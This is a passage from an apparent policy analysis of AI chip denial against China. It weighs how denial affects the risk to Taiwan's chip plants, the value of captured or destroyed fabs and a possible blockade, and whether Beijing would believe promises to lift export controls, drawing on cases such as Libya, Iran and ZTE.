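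If China did attack over chips alone, it would probably begin with something covert and limited, perhaps after its mineral restrictions had failed. Data centers outside the United States would be less risky targets than those inside it, because attacking them would be less likely to bring a full American response. A coalition that moved its computing power to the Gulf or Southeast Asia would therefore make it less risky to attack.

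## Whether denial makes an attack on Taiwan's chip plants more likely

Strict chip denial would probably make a Chinese attack on Taiwan somewhat more likely. China would lose less than it would today if the island's chip plants stopped, while the United States would still lose most of its new AI chips. But Beijing claimed Taiwan decades before anyone made chips there, and its decision whether to use force seems to depend mostly on politics, military readiness and what it expects Washington to do.

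### How much advanced chipmaking is still in Taiwan

Taiwan's share depends on which chips count as advanced. The research firm TrendForce counts the 16-nanometer generation, which is about a decade old, and everything newer. By that measure, Taiwan had 68% of the world's capacity in 2023 and the United States had 12%, according to I-Connect007's *China, US Bolster Semiconductor Independence*. Taiwan had nearly 80% of the capacity for generations that use extreme-ultraviolet machines. Collins and Erickson (2023), in *Silicon Hegemon*, put its share of the most advanced chips above 90%. That figure is the most relevant to AI because TSMC makes both Nvidia's and Google's processors.

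New plants abroad are slowly reducing Taiwan's share of advanced chip capacity. TrendForce put the share at 71% in 2021 and expected it to fall to 58% by 2030, according to I-Connect007's *U.S. to Hold Over 20% of Advanced Semiconductor Capacity by 2030*. By December 2025, the forecast for 2030 was 55%, with the United States at 28%, according to SemiMedia's *Global chip capacity shifts as U.S. advanced node share seen reaching 28%* (2025).

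TSMC is building much of the American capacity. In July 2026, it raised its planned investment in the United States to $265 billion (James, 2026, *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona*). Its first Arizona fab is already increasing production. TSMC planned to start installing machines in the second at the end of 2026 and in the third in September 2027 (Chen, 2026, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*). A fab usually needs a year or more after installation starts to produce large numbers of chips, so the United States would have only one TSMC fab working at scale if war broke out in 2027.

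Even that fab has depended on Taiwan. An AI processor isn't finished until a packaging plant joins it to its memory, and the first Nvidia wafer from Arizona had to go to Taiwan for this step, according to TechSpot. TSMC plans to build packaging plants in Arizona too. Samsung and Intel are possible alternatives to TSMC, and TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that both had 2-nanometer chips on the market before TSMC did. But those chips were for phones and laptops, and a company would have to redesign an AI processor before another manufacturer could make it.

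### The silicon shield and what denial does to it

The journalist Craig Addison introduced the idea of a "silicon shield" in a newspaper article in 2000 and a book in 2001. He compared Taiwan's electronics to Kuwait's oil, which the United States fought to protect in 1991. Tsai Ing-wen, then Taiwan's president, used the phrase in *Foreign Affairs* in 2021.

The thesis is that China has not attacked Taiwan because it needs Taiwan's chips, that other countries will defend Taiwan because they need the chips too, and that a war would ruin everyone, including China.

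Chip denial mainly weakens the argument that China will avoid attacking Taiwan's chip plants because it needs their chips. Lawfare makes this point about the existing controls, which have increasingly cut China off from Taiwan's best semiconductors. China still has a reason to protect the plants, because TSMC makes nearly all of the H200s it can buy, the chips its companies rent abroad and the chips smugglers bring in. A coalition that closed all three channels would remove that reason, but China would still need Taiwan's ordinary chips for the phones and laptops it assembles for export.

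For this reason, the business analyst Ben Thompson argued in 2025 that Washington should let Chinese companies use TSMC again and restrict chipmaking machines more tightly instead, so that Beijing would have a reason to keep the fabs safe. This policy would suit a government mainly worried about Taiwan, but it would defeat the purpose of a coalition trying to slow China's AI.

Denial has a less obvious effect on whether others would defend Taiwan. If the United States relies on a lead in chips, it has more reason to protect the island where they are made. Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) argues that cooperation on AI chips could strengthen Taiwan's silicon shield by deepening American interest in the island's security. However, a coalition that had paused its own AI companies would need fewer new chips, and Beijing might conclude that the coalition would fight less hard for the chip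 plants.

Some Americans would rather not fight for Taiwan's chip plants. *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap* (Goldstein, 2026) argues that protecting TSMC's plants cannot justify a war with a nuclear power. Goldstein suspects that TSMC's spending in Arizona may come to look like a bribe for American protection. Others have suggested defending Taiwan only until the United States can make enough chips itself. The Stimson Center warns that talk of taking Taiwan's best industry and then abandoning the island helps the Taiwanese politicians who say Washington can't be trusted.

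The claim that war would ruin everyone has the strongest support. Finviz, citing The New York Times, reported that an American industry group commissioned an estimate in 2022 of what a blockade would cost. Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that a war would cost about $10 trillion, or a tenth of the world's annual output.

| Estimated loss of output | United States | China | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
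| Blockade (industry estimate, 2022) | 11% | 16% | Not given |
| Blockade (Bloomberg, 2024) | 3% | 9% | 12% |
| War involving the US (Bloomberg, 2024) | 7% | 17% | 40% |

The estimates for a blockade differ by a factor of two to four, but both groups expect China to lose a larger share of its output than the United States would. Denying China AI chips beforehand would hardly change this, because most of China's losses would come from trade sanctions, disrupted shipping and shortages of ordinary chips.

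### Could China capture the fabs and run them?

A state that can't buy AI chips might want to take the factories that make them. The Chinese economist whom Copeland cited on sanctions said in 2022 that China "must seize TSMC". Robert Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, had warned a year earlier that if China absorbed Taiwan, the United States could go from two generations ahead in chips to two behind.

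Most analysts think a captured fab would soon stop working. Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favors a restrained foreign policy, pointed out in 2022 that even undamaged fabs would need supplies from the United States and its allies. They would need ASML to service its machines, Japanese companies to send chemicals, and American companies to keep providing software. China could replace some of these inputs for older chips, but not for the most advanced ones. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said an invasion would leave the company's factories "not operable".

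Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that ASML and TSMC could disable the extreme-ultraviolet machines remotely, and that ASML had told Dutch officials this. ASML therefore might not have to wait for the machines to break down. China's engineers might eventually get around a remote shutdown, but they would still need parts.

People could also stop production. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) lists the Taiwanese government, TSMC's employees, Taiwanese loyalists and American forces as possible saboteurs. Engineers who stayed at work could do serious damage just by being careless, since the process has hundreds of steps and a small error can spoil a whole batch of wafers. This makes a fab much less worth capturing than the oil fields Japan seized in 1942.

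Collins and Erickson take the contrary view seriously. They imagine China getting control of TSMC without invading:

1. In May 2027, China begins live-fire exercises around Taiwan and makes ships and planes stop at Chinese ports and airports for inspection. It promises that traffic serving the fabs will be safe.
2. Insurers warn shipping companies away. Food and fuel run low, and Washington doesn't send its navy through.
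3. By August, TSMC's market value has fallen from $700 billion to $300 billion. Chinese state investors offer to buy 51% of the company, and Beijing offers to protect all traffic to the island if Taiwan accepts.

At that price, the controlling stake would cost about $153 billion. The fabs would be undamaged, and the governments that could shut them down by withholding parts would lose the chips too if they did so. Collins and Erickson think some American allies, and powerful interests within the United States, might prefer to keep supplying a Chinese-owned TSMC.

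They call this scenario unlikely and describe several ways to block it. Taiwan's government could take a "golden share" with a veto over any sale, American courts could void sales made under threat, and TSMC's workers might refuse to cooperate. The scenario also works better if China wants to be the world's chip supplier than if it faces a coalition determined to impose a pause. That coalition would have a strong reason to stop sending parts, even if it had to go without new AI chips for years.

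China might still get something from idle fabs, such as machines that its own toolmakers could take apart and study, but that would be a small gain from a war.

### Why a state without the chips might want the fabs to stop

Once China is denied chips from Taiwan's plants, it would fall behind more slowly if nobody else could get them either. It could therefore benefit from attacking the plants even if it couldn't run them afterward. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which proposed deterrence by sabotage, makes this argument and concludes that an invasion would hurt the West's ability to develop and use AI much more than China's.

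A rough calculation shows how denial changes this motive. Suppose the United States has 12 units of computing power and would double it every year. China has 2 units if it can get foreign chips and 1 if it can't. These figures match Rhodium's gaps of 6× and 12× for 2027. Over the next two years, China's own fabs add 1.5 units, and foreign chips add 3 more if China can get them. If Taiwan's fabs stop, the United States gets a tenth of the new chips it would otherwise have added, and China gets no foreign chips.

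| Computing power two years later | Taiwan's fabs keep running | Taiwan's fabs stop |
|---|---|---|
| China can get foreign chips | US 48, China 6.5 (a 7× gap) | US 15.6, China 3.5 (a 4× gap) |
| China is denied foreign chips | US 48, China 2.5 (a 19× gap) | US 15.6, China 2.5 (a 6× gap) |

If Taiwan's chip plants were disabled, the United States would have about two-thirds less computing power than otherwise. If China had access to foreign chips, it would lose nearly half of its own computing power, and the American lead would shrink by two-fifths. Under complete denial, China would lose none, and the lead would shrink by two-thirds. China would therefore have a much stronger incentive to disable the plants under denial, at least if its leaders care mostly about the size of that lead.

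However, the United States would still be well ahead, because the chips it already had would keep running. The benefit to China also depends on its own fabs surviving the war. If sanctions and American missiles kept those fabs from adding any chips, the gap would be about 16×, hardly better for China than the 19× it would face without fighting.

A real pause would weaken the incentive further. If the coalition stopped adding chips altogether, the gap after two years would be about 5× whether or not Taiwan's fabs were running. If the coalition capped training but kept buying chips, China would still have a reason to attack, because the coalition could use those chips when the pause ended.

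China could also try to stop the fabs without a war. In August 2018 a computer virus spread through TSMC's machines and shut down several fabs for up to three days, apparently because of a mistake during a software installation. A deliberate cyberattack could do more damage and might be hard to trace. It would be closer to sabotaging data centers than to invading Taiwan, and it would probably appeal more than an invasion to leaders who wanted to slow their rivals at less risk.

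War games offer some evidence about what people do when they believe AI is decisive. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports on Intelligence Rising, a game in which players run governments and AI companies. In about a third of the most recent games, computing power was the main reason for China's actions toward Taiwan, and the Chinese military invaded and took over TSMC's fabs. This sharply set back American and other Western AI companies. China sometimes restarted production and benefited from it.

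Players in a game about an AI race presumably give AI more weight than the Politburo does, and they don't suffer the consequences of losing a war. The result is still a useful warning for a coalition that hopes to convince Beijing that superintelligence is near.

### Threatening to destroy the fabs first

In "Broken Nest", a 2021 article in the US Army War College's journal, Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's fabs if China invaded. They thought the United States could no longer be sure of stopping an invasion, so Taiwan should make itself not worth taking. An automatic mechanism might set off the destruction once an invasion was certain, so that Beijing couldn't hope Taiwan would back down at the last minute. The United States would evacuate TSMC's skilled workers, and China would lose its most important supplier of chips.

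American politicians later took up the idea. Robert O'Brien, Trump's former national security adviser, said in March 2023 that the United States and its allies would never let the fabs fall into Chinese hands. He compared this to Britain's 1940 attack on the French fleet, which kept the ships from Germany. Two months later Seth Moulton, a Democratic congressman, said that some people wanted to warn Beijing that the United States would blow up TSMC if China invaded Taiwan, though he said he wasn't endorsing this. Michèle Flournoy, a former Pentagon official on the same panel, called it a terrible idea that could cost the world economy $2 trillion in a year.

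Taiwan's defense minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, objected, saying the armed forces would not tolerate anyone bombing the island's facilities. Chen Ming-tong, then head of Taiwan's main intelligence agency, had argued in October 2022 that demolition was unnecessary because TSMC couldn't make advanced chips without ASML's machines and other foreign supplies.

Chen's point is strong because foreign suppliers could stop a captured fab by withholding parts and service, then restart it if Taiwan regained control. Explosives would make the shutdown somewhat more certain but would destroy an industry Taiwan would need after the war. An automatic trigger would also be dangerous because China regularly holds exercises that resemble the start of an attack.

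The threat's effect on China depends on what China wants. If it wanted to capture working fabs, the threat would help deter it. If it mainly wanted sovereignty over Taiwan, losing TSMC would only add to the enormous losses it already expected. But if China had already lost access to the chips and wanted its rivals to lose theirs, carrying out the threat would help China achieve its aim.

McKinney and Harris wrote before the controls of October 2022, when TSMC could still sell China many of its best products. In November 2024, TSMC stopped making advanced AI chips for Chinese customers. Each new restriction makes the fabs less valuable to China, so threatening to destroy them deters China less. A coalition that adopted total denial would be unwise to also rely on this threat.

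### How much chips count in Beijing

The newest US assessments suggest that war isn't close and that chips aren't the main consideration. US intelligence agencies judged in their annual report of March 18, 2026 that China's leaders did not plan to invade in 2027 and had no fixed timeline for unification, according to Taipei Times (2026). They listed the readiness of China's military, Taiwan's politics and the likelihood of American intervention among the factors Beijing would weigh. The report mentioned semiconductors as something a war would disrupt. The listed factors were only examples, so the list doesn't rule out chips as a motive.

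Chinese officials recognize that an amphibious invasion of Taiwan would carry "a high risk of failure", according to U.S. intelligence agencies quoted in *U.S. Intelligence* (Liang, 2026). China does publicly insist on unification as part of its plan for "national rejuvenation" by 2049, according to The Washington Times (2026), but that deadline is more than two decades away.

By October, American officials considered an invasion before 2028 increasingly unlikely, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026). Purges have left only two active members, including Xi, on a military commission that used to have seven. Officials also thought China had learned from the wars in Ukraine and Iran that it would have to win quickly and wasn't ready to. American forces in the Pacific still have a 2027 deadline, but the general who commands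 the US Army there described it as a target for readiness rather than a forecast, according to *Could China Invade Taiwan In 2027?* (2026).

Taiwan's presidential election in January 2028 matters more. Some Chinese officials hope it will bring in a friendlier government. One US official told reporters that 2028 could become "pretty sporty" if the ruling Democratic Progressive Party won a fourth term in a row. Ha (2026) reports in *China & Taiwan Update, December 1, 2026* that the party made great gains in the local elections of late November 2026 but failed to unseat opposition mayors in key cities. A coalition that imposed total denial in early 2028 might do so just as Beijing was losing hope of a peaceful solution.

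China's past behavior also suggests that politics matters more than chips. It held large drills around Taiwan after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited in August 2022, after President Lai Ching-te took office in May 2024, and after Washington announced an $11 billion arms package in December 2025. *The Pentagon's New China Report* (Erickson 2025) describes the last of these drills, which China called "Justice Mission 2025" and which included live-fire zones closed to ships and planes. They began three weeks after Trump agreed to sell China H200s, so better access to chips evidently didn't calm Beijing much.

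China held no comparable drills right after the chip controls of October 2022 or October 2023. It did deploy a large naval force after the December 2024 controls, but Taiwan's President Lai had just visited Hawaii and Guam. Drills are weaker evidence than a decision to go to war would be, but they are the best public record of what provokes a military response from China.

A war would also cost China far more than the chips would. A loss of 17% of output would cost it about $3 trillion in a year. Nvidia reportedly priced the H200 at about $27,000 for Chinese customers, so the two million they had ordered by January 2026 would cost about $54 billion. China's leaders would have to value frontier compute at roughly 55 times its market price for access alone to justify a war. They might if they believed AI would decide who rules the world, but their refusal of most of those H200s suggests that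 they don't believe this now.

An invasion could also fail. In 2022 the think tank CSIS ran a war game of a Chinese invasion 24 times. Taiwan stayed self-governing in most runs in which the United States fought, though the United States typically lost two aircraft carriers and about 3,200 troops in three weeks. China won in the version in which Taiwan fought alone.

Beijing's decision may therefore depend more on whether it expects America to intervene than on anything about the fabs. America has sent mixed signals about whether it would. Trump has held back an arms package worth about $14 billion and called it a "negotiating chip".

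The added risk from denial is still not negligible. *Superintelligence Strategy* refers to analysts who put the chance of an invasion within a decade in double digits. Suppose the chance is 15%, or about 1.6% a year, and total denial raises the yearly risk by half, to 2.4%. That increase is a guess, and the evidence on Beijing's priorities suggests it is high. Three years of denial would then add about 2.4 percentage points to the chance of war. If a war cost $10 trillion, the expected cost would be around $240 billion, not counting deaths. A coalition that thought unrestrained AI had even a 1% chance of killing everyone might accept that.

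### Blockade and pressure short of invasion

The reassuring American assessments mostly concern invasion. Prospects & Perspectives (2026), a Taiwanese policy series, notes that China could also use missile strikes, attacks on infrastructure or a blockade, all of which require less military skill than a landing. Messingschlager (2026), in *Trump's Taiwan Gamble*, considers limited pressure the main danger. China could present a partial blockade, or quarantine, as a customs inspection, and the United States would then have to decide whether to shoot first.

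Messingschlager thinks American policy may invite Chinese pressure on Taiwan. Washington increasingly treats its support for Taiwan as part of a bargain, and in January 2026 it linked lower tariffs to a $250 billion Taiwanese investment package. Beijing might infer that enough pressure would lead Trump to push Taipei for concessions, even if it doesn't believe Washington would abandon the island.

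A blockade could stop the fabs without damaging them. Chips are light enough to leave by air, but the power plants that supply the fabs burn imported gas, which arrives by ship. CSIS ran 26 war games of a blockade and reported in July 2025 that Taiwan's gas could run out in about ten days. Coal would last several weeks. Taiwan would have to ration electricity, and its fabs use a great deal. Several of the games escalated into much wider fighting.

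A blockade or quarantine is a more plausible response to denial than an attempt to capture or destroy the fabs, especially if mineral restrictions had already failed. China could threaten the world's supply of new AI chips and still settle, because it can reverse a blockade, unlike bombing. It could offer to let gas tankers through if the coalition lifted its controls, much as it has traded rare earths for concessions.

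A blockade would still be very risky for China. Bloomberg's estimate implies that it would reduce China's economic output by about 9%. China would also lose the element of surprise if it later chose to invade, and the United States could respond by stopping China's oil imports at sea.

A coalition that had paused AI development could go without new AI chips for a while, but it would still come under pressure to end a blockade of Taiwan quickly, either by force or by lifting its chip controls. The blockade would cut off fuel for Taiwan's 23 million people and stop shipments of the ordinary chips that car and phone makers around the world need.

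## Whether China would believe a promise to lift the controls

Coercive denial can get China to join a pause only if its leaders expect the controls to end once they comply. They have little reason to expect that now, because Washington has never told them what would end the controls and has changed its terms for selling AI chips several times since the spring of 2025. A coalition could make its promise more believable, but most ways of doing so would weaken its threat or give China chips that nobody could take back.

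### Why a stronger state's promise is harder to believe

The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that every threat contains a promise. "One more step and I shoot" works only on someone who believes they won't be shot if they stop. Political scientists call this promise assurance. Schelling thought assurance was harder to give when a state wants its rival to do something than when it wants the rival to stay put. A state that demands a retreat also has to convince its rival that it won't demand a further retreat afterward.

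Export controls make a promise of relief even harder to believe, because the punishment has already started. Officials who promise to lift controls have to rewrite rules and approve licenses, while a government that has threatened to bomb can keep a promise not to by doing nothing. In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly (2025) therefore expects promises of sanctions relief to be less believable than promises not to use force.

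Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, argue that power makes a state's threats more credible but its promises less so. A strong state can easily carry out a threat, but it can just as easily make another demand after a rival complies. It can make its promises more credible by building a reputation for restraint, which it earns by leaving rivals alone once they comply. In one of their examples, Mao Zedong concluded that the United States was bent on aggression after American troops crossed into North Korea in October 1950. He dismissed its later promises of restraint, and China entered the war.

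To test the theory, they surveyed 1,028 Americans in March 2018. Respondents read about an imaginary crisis in 2025, in which China demanded that Washington recognize its claim to islands that Japan controls and threatened to harass American forces nearby if Washington refused. The researchers randomly varied which country was stronger in the region. They also varied whether China had kept an earlier deal with Vietnam over other islands or had pressed Vietnam for more. Respondents then rated China's threat and its promise on five-point scales, and chose one of four responses, from accepting the demand to rejecting it at all costs.

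| Change in the story | Belief in China's threat | Belief in China's promise | Willingness to resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| China is stronger | +0.40 | −0.18 | −0.18 |
| China kept its deal with Vietnam | No effect | +0.34 | −0.29 |

Being stronger made China's promise less believable, as the theory predicts, but it made the threat more believable by about twice as much. On balance, it made Americans more willing to give in. Keeping the earlier deal made the promise more believable without weakening the threat. These effects are fairly small, and ordinary Americans imagining a crisis may not reason like China's leaders. Cebul and colleagues note that the typical respondent thought China only about as likely as not to carry out its threat, so more power could still make the threat more believable. If a target already believes the threat, more power may mostly add to its doubts about the promise.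 China is closer to being such a target, since Washington already withholds its best chips.

Pauly calls this trade-off the assurance dilemma. To make a threat frightening, a government recruits allies, passes laws and rallies public opinion, and all of these make it harder to stop. He gives three reasons why a target might expect punishment even if it complies:

- The coercer has several complaints and has tied the same punishment to all of them.
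- Someone else, such as a legislature or an ally, can carry on with the punishment.
- Complying would reveal something that leads the coercer to ask for more.

The earlier example with invented payoffs shows how the dilemma could prevent a deal. China signed if its estimates of how likely the coalition was to carry out its threat and to keep its promise added up to more than 4/3, so 70% for each was enough. Suppose the coalition then writes its controls into law, which raises China's estimate for the threat to 90% but lowers its estimate for the promise to 40%. The total falls from 1.4 to 1.3, and China refuses a deal it would have accepted under a weaker threat.

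### What happened to governments that complied

In December 2003 Libya agreed to give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programs. Its leader, Muammar Qaddafi, had feared throughout the secret talks that the United States and Britain would disarm him and attack anyway. The American invasion of Iraq that year frightened him, but according to Pauly he responded by asking for more assurance. American and British officials kept hard-liners out of the talks and privately showed Libya how much they already knew. Two days before the announcement, the British prime minister, Tony Blair, phoned Qaddafi to reassure him. The United States then lifted most of its sanctions and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006.

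In 2011 the United States and Britain helped rebels overthrow Qaddafi, although Britain had promised in a 2006 letter not to use force against Libya. Participants' accounts of the White House debate suggest that no senior official brought up the 2003 deal. The officials were worried about a massacre of Libyan civilians. So a promise can fail years later because of an unrelated crisis, without anyone deciding to break it.

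Iran's leaders knew how Qaddafi had ended up when they accepted limits on their nuclear program in 2015. The Obama administration had made its promise of sanctions relief easier to believe by limiting it to nuclear sanctions and leaving those over missiles and human rights for later. It also got Congress to pass a law limiting its own power to interfere with the relief.

President Trump left the nuclear deal in 2018, after his own administration had certified that Iran was complying, and made 12 demands of Iran. When Iran made its original concessions, sanctions had cut its oil exports to just over a million barrels a day. By 2020 the new sanctions had cut them to less than half a million, but Iran expanded its nuclear program instead of giving in. This is some of the best evidence that a government's response to sanctions depends on whether it trusts that concessions will get them lifted,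 as well as on how much they hurt, though the American demands had also grown. In 2021 Iran asked the Biden administration to guarantee that no later president would leave a revived deal. A senior American official called this "a reasonable-sounding demand that no real democracy can make." The United States has since gone to war with Iran, so it has now attacked both governments.

Even so, targets sometimes take the risk. Pauly counts 21 attempts to pressure a government over a nuclear weapons program, 15 of which won at least a partial or temporary concession. That is about twice the usual success rate for coercion.

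One Chinese company, ZTE, got the relief it was promised. In April 2018 the Commerce Department banned American suppliers from selling parts to ZTE, a telecom equipment maker that had broken a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE paid a $1 billion fine, replaced its board and accepted American-approved monitors, and Washington lifted the ban in July. The Senate had voted to restore the ban, but the final bill left that provision out. ZTE knew exactly what it had to do to get the ban lifted, whereas China's AI companies do not know exactly what they would have to do to get the chip controls lifted.

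Broad statistics on sanctions measure how often they end, but not how often compliance brings relief. *International Sanctions Termination, 1990–2018* (Attia and Grauvogel, 2023) covers 399 cases and finds that governments had lifted more than 73% of them by 2018. But fewer than a third of cases ended with full compliance, according to *The Termination of International Sanctions*, a project description from the German research institute GIGA. So more than half of the lifted sanctions must have ended without full compliance, which gives a target some reason to wait instead of complying.

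The dissertation *Ending Economic Coercion and the Consequences of Sanctions Removal* finds that sanctions are more likely to end if the government imposing them can monitor compliance and the target finds the promised relief attractive. It also finds that when sanctions return, the main cause is usually politics inside the country that imposed them. China is still under the arms embargoes that Western governments imposed after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989.

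### What the chip reversals taught Beijing

On April 9, 2025, the US government sent Nvidia a letter banning sales of its H20 chip to China. On the same day, Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 125%. In July, the administration told Nvidia that it would license those sales.

American officials gave conflicting reasons for lifting the ban on H20 chips. Rhodium Group distinguishes "foundational" controls, which are meant to hold back China's chip industry permanently, from "transactional" ones, which Washington imposes to trade away. The limits on chipmaking machines are foundational, and the brief ban on chip-design software was transactional. Nobody had said which kind the H20 ban was until July, when officials claimed they had always meant to trade it away. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked its removal to rare earths, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told the Senate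 a few weeks earlier that Washington would make no such trade. Because of this disagreement, Chinese officials can hardly tell what would lead Washington to reimpose the ban.

The price then changed twice. *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026) reports that Nvidia and AMD agreed in August 2025 to give the US government 15% of their revenue from these sales, after Trump first asked for 20%. In December he approved sales of the better H200 in return for 25%. The January 2026 rule also limited Nvidia's H200 sales to China to half the volume it sold in the United States, required an independent American laboratory to test the chips, and required buyers to show that they would keep the chips away from the military. None of these conditions required China to slow its AI development.

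Bauerle Danzman argues that case-by-case review has turned every export into a negotiation. The Biden administration's long, detailed rules were hard to trade away, but Trump's discretion lets him grant relief easily and withdraw it just as easily.

Beijing did not welcome the H20's return. Lutnick had said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. At the end of July, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security holes in the chip, which Nvidia denied, and officials then discouraged companies from buying it. According to Rhodium Group, an energy-efficiency rule from 2024 already technically barred Chinese data centers from installing H20s. Later Beijing held up most H200 imports too. This is a problem for any coalition that hopes to offer chips in exchange for a pause. Distrust makes China think relief from the controls is less likely, and it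 also makes that relief less valuable to China, which expects to lose it again.

The reversals show that Washington can relent quickly, even on a control that officials had defended on security grounds. But it relented in return for rare earths and revenue, so Beijing could reasonably conclude that pressure gets controls lifted. The reversals give Beijing no evidence about whether restraint in AI would also get them lifted.

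The bigger difficulty is that each arrangement has been short-lived. A swap of chips for minerals can work if both sides deliver within weeks, but a pause might have to last for years. In the earlier example, if China is 80% sure of the threat, it signs only if it thinks the promise has more than a 53% chance of holding. If any reversal counts as a total loss, the chance of reversal can be at most about 14% a year over a four-year presidential term, and Washington's recent rate of reversal looks much higher.

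Another weakness is that relief can expire without any action by Washington, as the Affiliates Rule shows. BIS suspended the rule for a year from November 10, 2025, as part of the mineral truce, and this November it extended the suspension until January 10, 2027. It has not repealed the rule, which will come back when the extension ends unless officials act again.

American politics gives China more reason to doubt the promise. In January 2026 Amodei called the H200 sales "crazy" and compared them to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). Some of the people most likely to support a pause are therefore also among those most likely to oppose lifting the controls in exchange for China joining it. Nvidia, by contrast, wants the sales and increased its spending on federal lobbying nearly sevenfold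 between 2024 and 2025.

### Ways to make relief believable

According to Bauerle Danzman, the Biden administration's goal was to keep as large a lead over China as possible. China could comply only by staying behind, and the better it did at AI, the more reason Washington would have to tighten the controls. A coalition that wanted a deal would have to replace this goal with a narrow written demand that China could meet, such as capping training runs at a stated size and admitting inspectors. It could also publish a list of the controls it would lift and the date each would end.

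China may doubt a promise to lift the controls because Washington has many other complaints about it, including espionage, military use of AI and the distillation of American models. Pauly describes North Korea's fear that Washington would relabel nuclear sanctions as missile or human rights sanctions after a deal, and China could fear that chip controls would return under a new justification. To prevent this, the coalition would have to promise in advance not to use AI chips as a punishment for anything else. It would lose significant leverage in those other disputes, and Congress would probably oppose the promise.

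The coalition could stage deliveries, releasing a batch of chips each time inspectors confirmed that China was keeping to the cap. Neither side would have to trust the other for long, and China would always want the next batch because new chips keep improving.

But delivered chips keep working if the deal collapses. If China received 50,000 H200s a month and walked out after a year, it would keep 600,000. Even the first batch could train the 500-billion-parameter model from the opening example in about five weeks. Smaller batches would reduce this risk but make the offer less attractive to a country that has already turned away hundreds of thousands of H200s. China might care more about chipmaking machines, which the coalition would least like to lose. If the deal collapsed, China would also be unable to get back the months it had spent not training.

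Chips could be built with verifiable limits on their use. For example, a chip could check its own location, or stop working unless its owner regularly renewed a digital license. The Chip Security Act, proposed in the US Congress, would require chipmakers to verify where their chips are. However, Rhodium Group reported in 2025 that support was growing for using inspectors rather than built-in tracking.

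A chip that Washington could switch off after a violation would ease the coalition's fear but worsen Beijing's, because Washington could also switch it off during a quarrel over Taiwan. Chinese regulators were already asking Nvidia about hidden controls in the H20, though the company said the chip had none. A limit that nobody could change after manufacture would be fairer. For example, a chip might run finished models normally but exchange data with other chips too slowly for large training runs. China could use it for years whatever Washington did, and the coalition would worry less about losing control of it. Engineers would still have to build such a chip, and Chinese experts would want to take it apart before they trusted it.

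Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan could promise to keep supplying China as long as it complied with the deal, even if an American president backed out. Their companies want the sales, so these governments have a reason to keep their word.

The Iran deal suggests that having other governments sign the promise might add little. The other signatories stayed in the deal when Trump withdrew, but he threatened to punish their companies for doing business with Iran, and many pulled out. The foreign direct product rule gives Washington similar power over chips. Washington might also be able to pressure a neutral country that held the reward. In September 2023 Iran released five Americans in exchange for $6 billion of its own money, which moved from South Korea to accounts in Qatar. Before Iran could spend any of it, Hamas attacked Israel, and Washington persuaded Qatar to freeze the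 money again.

Congress could write the relief into law, so that the controls would end automatically when inspectors certified compliance. Or it could give the controls an expiry date, as Pauly suggests for sanctions. Officials would then have to act to keep them in place, which is the reverse of how the Affiliates Rule works. Pauly also proposes a separate government office whose only job would be lifting sanctions. Between 2009 and 2019, the Treasury added about twice as many names to its sanctions lists as it removed.

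A law would be harder to reverse than a decision by Trump, but a later Congress could repeal it. Even a treaty approved by the Senate doesn't bind a president for good. George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after giving the required six months' notice. Setting a date for the controls to expire would weaken the threat to keep them, because China could refuse to sign an agreement and wait for them to lapse. Congress also often prefers to make relief harder, as it did in 2017 when it restricted the president's power to lift sanctions on Russia.

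Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, proposed a broader bargain in "Chips for Peace" (2024). He modeled it on Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 plan to share civilian nuclear technology with countries that accepted safeguards. Member countries would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits widely, and use their control of chips to stop outsiders from undercutting them. If China joined, it would get a continuing share of the benefits, which might be worth more to it than a one-time lifting of controls.

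O'Keefe wrote mainly about the United States and its allies, so Beijing might see the proposal as a club designed by its rivals. Many of the benefits would also be easy to cut off. A country that gets AI over the internet from an American data center can lose access overnight. Building the data centers in China would avoid this, but the chips would then be hard to recover. Atoms for Peace had the same problem. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, with heavy water from the United States.

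China could punish the coalition for breaking its promise, an ability that Libya and Iran mostly lacked. Pauly expects promises between equals to be more believable than those a strong state makes to a weak one, because either side can punish the other for cheating. If the coalition stopped delivering chips, China could expel the inspectors, resume training and cut off rare earths. Stockpiling enough minerals to ignore an embargo would make the coalition safer from this pressure, but it would also give China less reason to believe the promise.
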